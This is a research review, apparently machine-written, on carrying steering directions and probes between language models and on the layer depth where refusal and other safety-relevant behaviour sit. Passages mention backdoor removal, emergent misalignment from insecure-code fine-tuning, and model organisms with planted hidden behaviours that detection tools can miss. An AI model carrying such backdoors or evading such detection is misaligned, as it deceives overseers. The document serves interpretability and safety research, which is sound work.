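For refusal, adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the ordinary questions was enough for recovery to average 102%, though it was only 44% in the worst of 500 runs. These figures are for one steering strength per target. Over the whole range of strengths, a carried direction had 95% of the effect of the target's own direction when the map included the full set of added prompts.

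The ARC results are less certain. For the map fitted on ordinary questions, the 95% interval runs from −23% to 46%. That map's training data included 600 ARC questions, but without candidate answers. The correctness direction applies to activations for a question followed by an answer, and the training data contained no text of that kind.

With the extra prompts, refusal and TruthfulQA recovery were about the same within model families as between them, and differences in size hardly mattered. On ARC, however, directions from the two smallest models often transferred badly. The correctness and sentiment tools also carried over between instruction-tuned models and four base models, so similar instruction tuning can't be the whole reason they transfer.

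### Why the choice of prompts matters

A map can't carry a direction well if its training data hardly vary along that direction. Activations for school maths problems contain almost no information about how refusal in one model corresponds to refusal in another, and ridge regression shrinks such directions towards zero. Armstrong and colleagues turned this idea into a coverage score. Let sᵢ be the total squared variation of the source's training activations along their i-th main axis, and aᵢ the component of δ along that axis. The regression in effect keeps a share sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ) of each component. The coverage score is the length of what remains, relative to the original length:

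$$c=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i a_i^2\left(\frac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda}\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}}$$

Suppose λ is 1 and δ is (0.6, 0.8). If the training prompts' variation is 99 along the first axis and 0 along the second, the regression keeps 99% of δ's first component and none of its second, so c is 0.59. Adding prompts that vary just as much along the second axis raises c to 0.99.

Armstrong and colleagues also proved a bound on how far a carried direction can be from the target's own. The argument has three steps:

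1. Assume that the target's activation y depends linearly on the source's activation x, so that y = xA + b plus noise that averages zero whatever x is. The same A and b must hold for the prompts used to fit the map and for those that define the tool.
2. The target's own direction is then δA on average. The carried direction is the same, except that A acts only on the part of δ that the regression keeps.
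3. The two therefore differ only because of the part that the regression discards. The angle θ between them satisfies

$$\sin\theta\le\kappa\sqrt{1-c^2},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert}{\lVert\delta A\rVert}$$

Here κ is at least 1, and it is large if A shrinks δ much more than it shrinks other directions. For refusal, average coverage was 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with the full set of added prompts. If κ were 2, the angle would be at most about 72 degrees and 12 degrees, respectively. For ARC, coverage reached only 0.83 even with the added prompts, so the bound limits the angle only if κ is below about 1.8, but recovery was still 88%.

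The argument depends mostly on the assumption in its first step. A nonlinear map increased the share of variance explained by only about 0.05, which gives the assumption some support. But at mid-depth the linear map explained just 47% of the variance, and the proof treats the rest as noise. If some of the rest differs systematically between harmful and harmless requests, the target model's own direction will include a component that the carried direction lacks.

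Across more than 16,000 runs, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was about 0.7 for refusal and correctness and 0.45 for sentiment. Average recovery was 99% for refusal directions with coverage of at least 0.95 and 4% for those with coverage below 0.8. This relation mostly reflects differences between maps. Among pairs of models with the same kind of map, fitted on ordinary questions, coverage was unrelated to refusal recovery. Coverage can therefore indicate whether the prompts are adequate, but not which two models correspond well.

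Poor coverage also explains an apparent conflict with earlier work. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) reported that maps fitted on one domain fail on others, with an average R² of −3.83. A negative R² means the map predicts worse than guessing the average activation. In the study of 11 models, Armstrong and colleagues reproduced such failures, with an average R² of 0.48 on a map's own domain and −1.94 on the others. A single map fitted on all nine domains scored 0.47, almost as high as the separate maps on their own domains. But a map fitted on eight domains still scored −0.62 on the ninth, so even varied training data don't guarantee a good fit on a new kind of text.

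### Weaker results in other studies

Oozeer and colleagues transferred steering vectors between models of up to 3 billion parameters in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025). One vector was for removing a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Armstrong and colleagues point out that Oozeer's team trained the maps between models on data from each task, which should give the maps good coverage.

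Syed (2026) had much less success in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*. Syed fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code, which made them put code in answers to unrelated questions. Each model's direction was its average final-layer activation after fine-tuning minus the average before. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the number of answers with stray code by between 21 and 51 out of 115. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect in three of the four models.

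Syed then used ridge regression to carry the directions between models. Six of the 12 carried directions reduced the number of answers with stray code by 13 to 46, but in all six cases a random direction of the same length had at least half as large an effect.

One possible reason is that the vector carried from Qwen to Llama was longer than Llama's own, and long enough to suppress the stray code in almost any direction. Random vectors of the carried vector's length had a large effect on Llama, while those as long as Llama's own had almost none. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by applying carried directions at the same strength as the target model's own. Another possible reason is that Syed seems to have fitted the maps only on activations from before fine-tuning, which would leave out the change that the direction represents.

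Model size may also affect transfer. In *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (2026), Agarwal found that steering transferred for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters but got worse below that. But transfer can still work well with small targets. The two smallest in Armstrong and colleagues' study, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, had refusal recoveries of 97% and 102%.

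Agarwal's measure also makes the results hard to interpret. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), carried directions had an effect in 71.0% of cases, compared with 68.0% for the target models' own directions and 65.7% for a baseline. The advantage of carried directions wasn't statistically significant. The targets' own directions barely beat the baseline, so a carried direction has little effect to recover.

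Transfer can be uneven even within one model family. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) carried probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M with little loss of accuracy. They also took directions that change the language of a model's answers and carried them from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, but these worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others.

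They also carried whole SAEs, which Armstrong and colleagues didn't test. In Gemma, the carried SAEs left 21% to 42% of the variance in the larger model's activations unexplained. One reason is that a carried SAE can detect and write only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. Carried SAEs were still useful as starting points for further training, and in Pythia they cut the computation needed to reach a high level of explained variance by 30% to 50%.

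### Reading and steering

A direction that works as a probe in another model may not work for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared both uses in three models from different families, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They carried the two kinds of direction by different rules. Researchers add a steering direction to the target's activations, so it should go through the map from source to target. A probe w scores activations, so one can map the target's activation h back to the source and score it there:

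$$w^{\top}(Mh)=(M^{\top}w)^{\top}h$$

where M is the matrix of the map from target to source (its constant term shifts all scores equally). The carried probe is therefore Mᵀw.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted the maps on neutral text, at a relative depth of about 0.44, and tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment. Carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Carried steering directions had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own directions, and did worse than carried probes in 11 of the 12 combinations of concept and model pair.

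This doesn't show that models agree less about how to use information than about how to represent it. The target's own probes were nearly perfect, which makes differences between probes look smaller. On a scale that corrects for this, carried probes kept 65% to 79% of their performance, and steering did worse in nine of the 12 combinations. The maps probably also had poor coverage, since they explained 48% to 70% of the variance in neutral text but only 13% to 47% in the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Adding unlabelled texts of those kinds might narrow the gap.

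Even within one model, the direction that best detects a property isn't necessarily the best one for changing it. For truthfulness, steering with the best probes had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference between average activations. A probe can be accurate by relying on anything that varies with the property, including things that don't influence the model's answer.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for information that models share but don't use. They trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether it would answer a problem correctly, then applied the probe to other models. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the most predictive part of a model's activations changed only 1.5% of answers on problems that all 14 models in the main comparison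 could solve, and 5.5% on a larger set that at least ten models could solve.

Usama and Chang conclude that models share information about correctness but hardly use it. The evidence is limited. The probe was only about three percentage points better than guessing, so removing what it found was unlikely to change many answers. Every model could also contain a signal that a problem is difficult without that signal helping it choose an answer. The correctness direction in Armstrong and colleagues' study differs because it compares candidate answers to one question. But they used it only to score answers, so their results don't show that the target models rely on it either.

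### What a successful transfer shows

The 102% recovery for refusal is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks. If two models each separated harmful from harmless requests along a single axis and had nothing else in common, a map fitted on both kinds of request would still send one axis to the other, because that best predicts the target's activations. Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction built in the target itself from the 16 requests of each kind gave 97% recovery. They still regard the transfer as evidence that the two models' mechanisms correspond.

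Shuffling the pairs of activations within each kind of request before fitting the map would test how much the models need to have in common. An activation for one harmful request in the source would then be paired with one for a different harmful request in the target. If recovery stayed near 100%, the transfer would show only that both models separate the two kinds of request and that the target's refusals depend on this separation.

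With ordinary questions, which no one had chosen to be harmful or harmless, the map still carried 54% of the refusal effect and none of the effect of random directions. This result is in some ways more informative, because it means that two models' representations of ordinary questions must contain some information about how their refusal directions correspond.

In the sentiment and correctness results, the source's labels also supplied information that obvious groupings in the target's unlabelled activations didn't. With 256 unlabelled reviews, a sentiment probe based on the target's main axis of variation was 22 percentage points less accurate than the target's own probe, while a carried probe was as accurate as the target's own. On ARC, the main axis did worse than the model's normal answers, while the carried direction recovered 88%.

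A linear map can carry any property that both models represent linearly, whichever heads and neurons produce it, so none of these results require the two models to compute a property in the same way. For example, in *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026), a ridge map between Pythia models with 1.4 billion and 410 million parameters had an R² of 0.84, but the models' weights corresponded only weakly. Projecting the larger model's weights down to the smaller size destroyed their function.

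### Transfer at different depths

Armstrong and colleagues transferred their tools between models at relative depths of 0.5 and 0.75, both within the range where Bali and colleagues found that attention heads match worst between training runs. The two studies used different models, but the results suggest that directions can transfer even in layers where attention heads match poorly.

They tested each tool at only one depth per target, so recovery can't be plotted against depth. But they did compare how well maps predicted activations at five depths, and how similar the activations were without a map:

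| Relative depth | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the map (R²) | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Linear CKA | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Similarity of distances between prompts (RSA) | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Overlap of ten nearest neighbours | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

All four measures are highest at a depth of 0.25 and lower at the output, with no clear dip in the middle. Kapoor and colleagues found a similar decline when comparing seeds of image networks, as did Ren and colleagues for seeds of BERT. The table starts at a depth of 0.25, so it doesn't cover the first layers.

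The fit of a map also poorly predicts whether a tool will transfer. At a depth of 0.75, the maps fitted on ordinary questions explained only 38% of the variance, yet with the extra prompts the TruthfulQA direction recovered 98%. For a tool to transfer, the map has to be accurate along one direction, which may account for very little of the variance.

Usama and Chang report a much sharper change with depth. They divided each of their models at the first layer where a probe could predict whether the model's answer would be right. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They argue that findings about how models process input should carry over, while findings about reasoning in later layers are unlikely to. But they also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Armstrong and colleagues' successful transfers at 0.75 depth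 are further evidence against a general barrier to transfer in later layers.

Most other studies also chose a single depth. Syed used only the final layer, and *VERS* (2026), which carries a steering direction from a small Qwen model to larger ones, used a depth of about 70% in each model. But matching layers by relative depth isn't always best. Chen and colleagues used SVCCA to find the most similar layer in the larger model. The middle of Pythia-70M matched a point a third of the way through Pythia-160M, while the matching layers in the two Gemma-2 models were both nearly 80% of the way through.

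In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict every layer of a target model from a learned weighted mixture of a source model's layers. They did this for 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The largest weights were mostly near the same relative depth, but when the models had different numbers of layers, the match shifted away from that depth around the middle layers. Each target layer drew on several neighbouring source layers, and predictions were worse when the researchers allowed only one.

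This doesn't necessarily mean that a layer has several counterparts. Neighbouring layers of the residual stream are similar, and combining several similar inputs can improve a prediction by averaging out their differences. The practical gain was modest for a probe that detects false answers, whose average AUC rose from 0.646 with fixed relative depth to 0.683 for models of similar size. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect detection. Sudakov and colleagues chose the best layer for each probe, so this test doesn't compare transfer at different depths.

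### Directions in retrained copies

All of these studies carried directions between different released models rather than between training runs of one model with different seeds. Transfer between such runs should be easier, because they share their data and design. If a direction carries over from Llama to Qwen, it should also carry over between two training runs of Llama. This is an inference, and it may not hold for very small models, where directions sometimes have little effect even in the model they came from.

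McCann ran the closest thing to a direct test, moving steering vectors between seeds of Pythia-70M without fitting a map between the models. The three vectors, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, changed the other seeds' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the seed they came from. But this measures only how much the predictions changed, not whether they became more positive or moved towards larger numbers, so a random vector might have changed them as much.

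The ten seeds of Pythia-410M would allow a much better test. A team could fit a map between every pair of seeds at each of the 24 layers, use it to carry a sentiment direction from one seed to the other, and plot recovery against depth. They would also need to report the effect of each seed's own direction at every layer, because recovery means little where that effect is small. Measuring attention-head stability in the same runs would show whether directions transfer less well in the layers where heads match worst.

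## The depth at which safety-relevant behaviour is found

In small retrained models, attention heads match worst at a relative depth of 0.4 to 0.8. Researchers also tend to look for refusal, and for other behaviour that matters for safety, at around this depth. Together, these facts suggest a worrying argument:

1. Models carry out safety-relevant computation in their middle layers.
2. The middle layers differ more between training runs than the layers at either end.
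3. So findings about safety are the least likely to hold in another model.

If this is right, a team that worked out what makes one model refuse a request would have to redo almost all of that work for the next model, while findings about grammar might carry over. Most of the evidence on where safety-relevant behaviour is found concerns refusal, which is common in chat models and easy to recognise.

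### Where refusal turns up

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed a candidate refusal direction for each layer and for each token between the end of a request and the start of the answer. From these they picked the one whose removal most reduced refusals of harmful requests, as long as it met three conditions:

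- Adding it made the model more likely than not to refuse harmless requests.
- Removing it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless requests.
- It came from the first 80% of the layers.

The chosen layers range in relative depth from 0.26 in Llama-2 70B to 0.78 in Qwen 72B, with a median of 0.56. Ten of the 13 lie between 0.4 and 0.8, and the other three, at 0.26 to 0.38, are all in Llama models. This clustering is partly due to the 80% limit, which kept Arditi and colleagues from choosing a layer in the last fifth of a model. They set the limit because a direction close to the output might only block words such as "I" that begin a refusal. If they had picked at random from the layers they allowed, six or seven of the 13 would typically lie between 0.4 and 0.8, and ten or more would do so about 5% of the time. The real chance is higher, because models from one family tend to resemble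 each other.

Another approach is to look for a band of layers. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), Li, Yao and colleagues first looked for the depth at which activations for harmful and harmless requests begin to diverge. They then adjusted the edges of the band by scaling the layers' weights and checking how this affected refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists the resulting bands. In the three models with 32 layers, they are layers 6 to 12 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 for Llama-2-7b-chat and 11 to 15 for Phi-3-mini. In gemma-2b-it, which has 18 layers, the band is layers 6 to 11, and it is the only one that extends past its model's halfway point. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026), Li, Su and colleagues tried to reproduce the bands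 in the same four models but could not identify any.

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) also scaled layers, but one at a time, and picked out layer 13 in both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, at a relative depth of about 0.41. The search began at layer 11, on the grounds that earlier layers are not sensitive to safety, so it could not have found any layer before 11.

Lee and colleagues used activations instead of weights. They compared six chat models with copies that had stopped refusing after further training. They ran both on the same text and replaced the copy's activations at one layer with the original's. This made little difference in early layers, but from a certain depth onwards the copy refused again. That depth was between 0.47 and 0.53 of the way through the layers in four of the models, 0.65 in Qwen2.5-14B and 0.81 in Yi-1.5-9B.

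Results for attention heads differ. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, disturbed each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7b-chat and found that only a few mattered much for refusal. The most important was in layer 2 of 32. *ASGuard* (2025) reran the method and found relevant heads spread over early and late layers.

The table also includes Syed's direction for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can lead it to behave badly on other tasks.

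| Study | What the researchers located | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Refusal direction in 13 chat models | 0.26–0.78 |
| *Safety Layers* | Band of layers in four chat models | 0.19–0.61 |
| *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* | Layer most sensitive to scaling in Llama 3 and 3.1 | 0.41 |
| Lee and colleagues | Point from which the original's activations restore refusal, six chat models | 0.47–0.81 |
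| Zhou and colleagues | Most important head for refusal in Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.06 |
| *ASGuard* | Heads important for refusal | Early and late |
| Syed | Emergent misalignment direction in four models | 1 (chosen in advance) |

Different methods locate safety-relevant behaviour at different depths even in the same model. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the most important head is at a relative depth of 0.06, the band of safety layers runs from 0.19 to 0.44, and the refusal direction comes from 0.44. In Llama 3 8B, the band runs from 0.19 to 0.38 and the direction comes from 0.38. Most of these depths are earlier than the range where attention heads match worst between training runs.

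Researchers also can't infer much about where deception or harmful personas are located from where refusal is located. A model may lie to its users with different components from those it uses to refuse requests, and at a different depth. Syed's result doesn't help locate emergent misalignment either, because Syed looked only at the final layer.

### Steering at three depths

The best comparison across models comes from Armstrong and colleagues, who used one procedure at relative depths of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. At each depth they computed a model's own refusal direction, added it at five strengths, and recorded the highest share of harmless requests that the model refused at any strength. This was a check on their transfer experiments, for which they had already chosen a depth of 0.5.

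| Model | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2% | 50% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38% | 88% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 100% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| Phi-3-mini | 58% | 94% | 97% |

An eleventh model, Mistral-7B, seldom refuses even harmful requests and never went above 20%.

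Steering produced refusals at least half the time in four of these ten models at a depth of 0.25, in nine at 0.5 and in seven at 0.75. The middle is a good first guess, but a researcher who tested only Llama-3.1-8B would conclude that refusal depends on the first half of the network, and one who tested only Qwen2.5-72B would conclude that it depends on the second half. If Armstrong and colleagues had used a depth of 0.5 for every model, they would have found no usable refusal direction in Qwen2.5-72B.

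The difference between Llama and Qwen also appears in Arditi and colleagues' results for older models. Their refusal directions for Qwen come from depths of 0.53 to 0.78, while four of their five for Llama come from 0.44 or earlier. This suggests that a family's design or training influences where refusal is easiest to steer. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are nearly the same size and both have 80 layers.

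Steering can fail for several reasons, which a sweep with only three depths can't distinguish. At depth 0.75 in Llama-3.1-8B, the layers that turn the direction into a refusal may already have run, or the average difference between harmful and harmless requests may mostly reflect something other than refusal. At depth 0.5 in Qwen2.5-72B, the relevant information may not have formed yet, or later layers may counteract the change.

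### Finding information in a layer and computing it there

The argument depends on the middle layers computing whatever leads to a refusal. Most of the evidence shows only that researchers can read or change it in those layers. Barez and colleagues give a general warning against concluding too much from the presence of information in a network.

A layer adds to the residual stream, so a direction written early can remain readable at every later depth. Let Δ stand for the average over harmful requests minus the average over harmless ones, let aₖ be what layer k adds, and let r be the direction. Then

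$$r^\top\Delta h_\ell=r^\top\Delta h_0+\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}r^\top\Delta a_k$$

The left side is the gap that a probe can use at layer ℓ. The terms in the sum show which layers created it. How well a probe does also depends on how much activations vary within each group. In this invented example, two layers of an eight-layer model create the whole gap:

| Layer | Adds to the gap | Total gap | Spread within each group | Probe accuracy |
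|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 77% |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 84% |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 91% |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 98% |
| 7 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 84% |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 69% |

The accuracies are calculated assuming that both groups follow a bell curve and that the probe's threshold is halfway between them. Layers 3 and 4 produce all of the difference between the groups, but the probe works best at layer 6, a relative depth of 0.75, because that layer has less unrelated variation along the probe's direction.

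In the four models Lee and colleagues checked, the depth from which the original's activations restored refusals differed from the depth at which the model finished writing the refusal direction. The last layers to write the direction came later in two models and earlier in the other two. The direction still affected refusals at the final layer.

Language models can represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests without safety training. Lee and colleagues trained probes on three base models that had received none. The probes had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.94 (0.5 is guessing), compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for the corresponding chat models. A classifier given only which words each request contained scored about 0.84. Much of what a probe for harmful requests detects is therefore the topic of the request, which any competent language model represents.

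The measure also affects where the distinction between harmful and ordinary requests seems to begin. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compares whole activations by cosine similarity and finds that the two kinds of request look alike in the lower layers and diverge from the middle layers onwards. According to *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024), simple classifiers can tell them apart at an early stage. Both findings can be true because a classifier can separate activations that have a high cosine similarity. For example, the activations (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, but a classifier can separate them by the sign of the second number.

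Middle layers also do well on tasks unrelated to safety. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) took activations from every layer of several language models and used them for 32 tasks, such as classifying texts and grouping similar ones. On nearly every task, activations from some intermediate layer worked better than those from the last one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Skean and colleagues suggest that these layers have discarded low-level noise without yet losing useful information, while the last layer is too specialised in predicting the next token.

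*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews similar results. In one, multilingual models' activations for different languages became more alike until about three quarters of the way through the model, then less alike. A probe for almost any property of a text's meaning is therefore likely to work well somewhere in the middle layers. If a probe for refusal or deception also works well there, this is weak evidence of a special safety mechanism in those layers.

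### One location or several

A search for where a model computes refusal also has to account for different kinds of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds, including refusals for safety, for lack of an ability, and because the request is unclear. Each kind has its own direction in the model's activations, and the directions for safety refusals are more similar to each other than to the rest. Steering with any of the 11 directions has much the same effect, apparently because they share a core of SAE features and differ in other features that affect the style of the refusal.

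*Minionese* (2026) describes two 2025 results on refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal in one model. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for whether a request is harmful, which they read at the request's tokens, from a direction for refusing, which they read at the tokens after it. A model can keep representing a request as harmful even when it doesn't refuse. Two studies could therefore report different depths for "refusal" if one located the recognition of harm and the other the decision to refuse.

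Li and colleagues tested whether the location of safety-relevant behaviour depends on the requests researchers use to find it. They collected ten sets of harmful requests, used each to identify the parts of a model most important for safety, and divided the number of parts that appeared in all ten results by the number that appeared in any. For individual weights and neurons, this overlap was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72. For neurons alone, it was between 0.48 and 0.62, and it fell to between 0.14 and 0.19 when they excluded neurons that were also important for ordinary requests.

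These figures make the results look less consistent than comparing them two at a time would. Suppose each of the ten results contains 100 neurons, 90 shared by all ten and 10 found in no other. Any two results then overlap by 90/110, or 0.82, but the overlap of all ten is only 90/190, or 0.47. The low figures after the correction still matter for transfer, because if two sets of requests lead to different neurons in the same model, finding different neurons in a retrained copy doesn't show that the copy works differently.

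### Planted behaviours and the choice of layer

Developers deliberately train refusal into chat models. To test whether tools can uncover undisclosed behaviours, researchers often build "model organisms", models trained to show a particular behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 of them from two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The behaviours, all harmless, were giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts.

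They planted each behaviour by several methods, including training on example conversations, on documents that describe the behaviour, and on pairs of better and worse answers. In one version they mixed such pairs into OLMo's original preference training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice. They adjusted the amount of training so that different versions showed the same behaviour about equally often. In the OLMo models, the cake advice appeared in roughly 30% of relevant answers, the Italian food behaviour in 12% and the submarine behaviour in 75% to 80%.

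The training method strongly affected whether tools detected the behaviour, even though the versions behaved alike. The activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words, usually did worst or second worst on the versions with integrated training. Its average accuracy was 16% on new models that learned the behaviour by imitating a model organism's answers, compared with 41% on the organisms that Szablewski and colleagues trained directly. The ranking of the training methods often changed with the behaviour, the tool and the base model.

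The choice of layer also mattered, but no depth was best overall. In the 16-layer OLMo models, activation oracles worked at both layer 7 and layer 14. Results often differed greatly between the two layers, but which layer was better varied. Steering revealed the Italian-food preference much better at layer 7 than at later layers, but for submarines it worked much better at the later layers.

Szablewski and colleagues report that the logit lens, which checks which output tokens a layer's activations favour, more often worked much better at later layers. This is partly because the tool applies the output layer's vectors directly to earlier activations, and these vectors suit activations near the output. Not all the scores they list fit the pattern. For the Italian-food model with integrated training, the score at layer 7 is almost nine times the score at layer 14, though much of that difference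 may be noise.

For safety, this means that a tool can fail on a second model for reasons that have little to do with differences between training runs. A team that uses the same tool at the same layer in both models may miss a behaviour that could have been detected at another layer. Szablewski and colleagues used very small models and harmless behaviours, so the size of these effects in larger models is uncertain.

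### Directions are not attention patterns

The argument's most serious flaw is that its two premises concern different parts of the model. The evidence that refusal sits near the middle comes mainly from directions in the residual stream, while the evidence that the middle layers are the least reproducible comes mainly from attention patterns.

| Unit | Where it turns up for refusal | Do the middle layers match worst between runs? |
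|---|---|---|
| Directions in the residual stream | Mostly between 0.25 and 0.8 | Probably not. Agreement between whole layers declines towards the output or changes little |
| Attention heads | Layer 2 of 32 in one model, and early and late layers in another test | Yes in small models, though the lack of a correction for chance may exaggerate the dip |

The conclusion follows only if the same kind of unit produces safety-relevant behaviour in the middle layers and is least reproducible there. The evidence suggests that directions in the middle layers do produce such behaviour, but not that they reproduce poorly. Armstrong and colleagues transferred refusal directions between models at depths of 0.5 and 0.75 with little loss, once their maps included suitable prompts. McCann rotated the residual streams of different Pythia seeds into alignment and found the best match in the middle layers.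 There is evidence that attention heads are least reproducible in the middle layers, but not that the heads responsible for safety-relevant behaviour are located there.

The evidence on heads is limited, however. Zhou and colleagues identified their layer 2 head by forcing heads to spread their attention evenly over all earlier positions. When they instead shrank heads' outputs almost to zero, refusals across a set of requests hardly changed, and the ten most important heads were nearly all different. A head with the wrong attention pattern still writes to the residual stream, and in layer 2 that can disturb every later layer. The large effect may therefore reflect damage to later layers more than the head's normal role in refusal. Heads in the middle layers could turn out to be more important under another method.

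Heads in the middle layers may write the refusal direction. If those heads differ between runs, the way a model produces refusals might not carry over even if the direction does. This is plausible, and would be a good reason not to expect a list of refusal heads to hold in a retrained model. But it supports a narrower conclusion than the original argument, because a probe or a steering vector could still transfer.

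Even this version of the argument uses a layer's average to draw a conclusion about particular heads. Many middle heads lack a close match in other runs, but some have one, and the average may not apply to safety heads because researchers select them for their unusually large effects. Bali and colleagues found weak evidence that heads with larger effects are less stable than others in the same layer. This would support the argument, but they measured effects on general prediction in models that don't refuse requests.

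The argument also fails to show that findings about safety are the *least* likely to transfer. Skean and colleagues' results suggest that many ordinary properties of a text are also easiest to read in the middle layers. If findings about these layers transferred badly, findings about sentiment or topic would be affected as much as findings about refusal.

### What a direct test would need

No published study seems to have repeated a chat model's pretraining or safety training with several seeds and then compared the resulting models' safety mechanisms by depth, though some results come close.

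Szablewski and colleagues trained each OLMo version of the cake behaviour three times, with the training data in a different order each time. The tools' scores were nearly always similar across the three runs, and varied far less than they did between training methods. This is mildly reassuring, but the tools were generally bad at detecting this behaviour, which left less room for their scores to differ. All three runs also started from the same pretrained model. The main scores use each model's best layer, so a behaviour could move from layer 7 to layer 14 without changing them much.

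Lee and colleagues included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3, two chat models that different teams made from the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B. Refusals returned from layer 17 in the first and layer 15 in the second. A separate set of runs on the first model also gave layer 15, so the two-layer difference is within the measurement uncertainty. Across models with different pretraining, the relative depth at which refusals returned ranged from 0.47 to 0.81. These results are consistent with pretraining largely determining the depth, but one pair of models with a shared base isn't enough to establish that.

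Zhou and colleagues found considerable overlap between the most important heads in Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b, which share a base model. When they replaced the Llama chat model's attention weights with those of its base model and left the rest unchanged, it refused almost as reliably as before. Safety training may therefore mostly use heads already formed in pretraining. If so, repeating only the safety training would understate how much safety mechanisms vary, because the variation between heads comes from pretraining.

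A direct test should repeat both stages. A team could give each of the ten Pythia-410M seeds the same safety training three times, with a different seed each time, after checking that models this small learn to refuse reliably. For pretraining seed i and safety-training seed j, let dᵢⱼ be the depth at which steering towards refusal works best:

$$d_{ij}=\mu+u_i+v_{ij}$$

Here μ is the average depth, uᵢ is the part that depends on pretraining, and vᵢⱼ is the part that varies between repetitions of the safety training. If u varies much more than v, one chat model's refusal depth is a good guide to the refusal depth of other chat models with the same base model, but a worse guide to that of a model with new pretraining.

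To find out whether safety findings transfer especially badly, the team would also need an ordinary property such as sentiment for comparison. They could carry both kinds of direction between seeds at every depth and calculate

$$G=\big(R^{\text{refusal}}_{\text{middle}}-R^{\text{refusal}}_{\text{ends}}\big)-\big(R^{\text{sentiment}}_{\text{middle}}-R^{\text{sentiment}}_{\text{ends}}\big)$$

where R is recovery. Suppose recovery for refusal is 70% in the middle layers and 90% at the ends. If the figures for sentiment are 72% and 91%, G is −1 percentage point, so the middle layers are a harder place to transfer anything. If they are 88% and 90%, G is −18 points, and refusal has a problem of its own.
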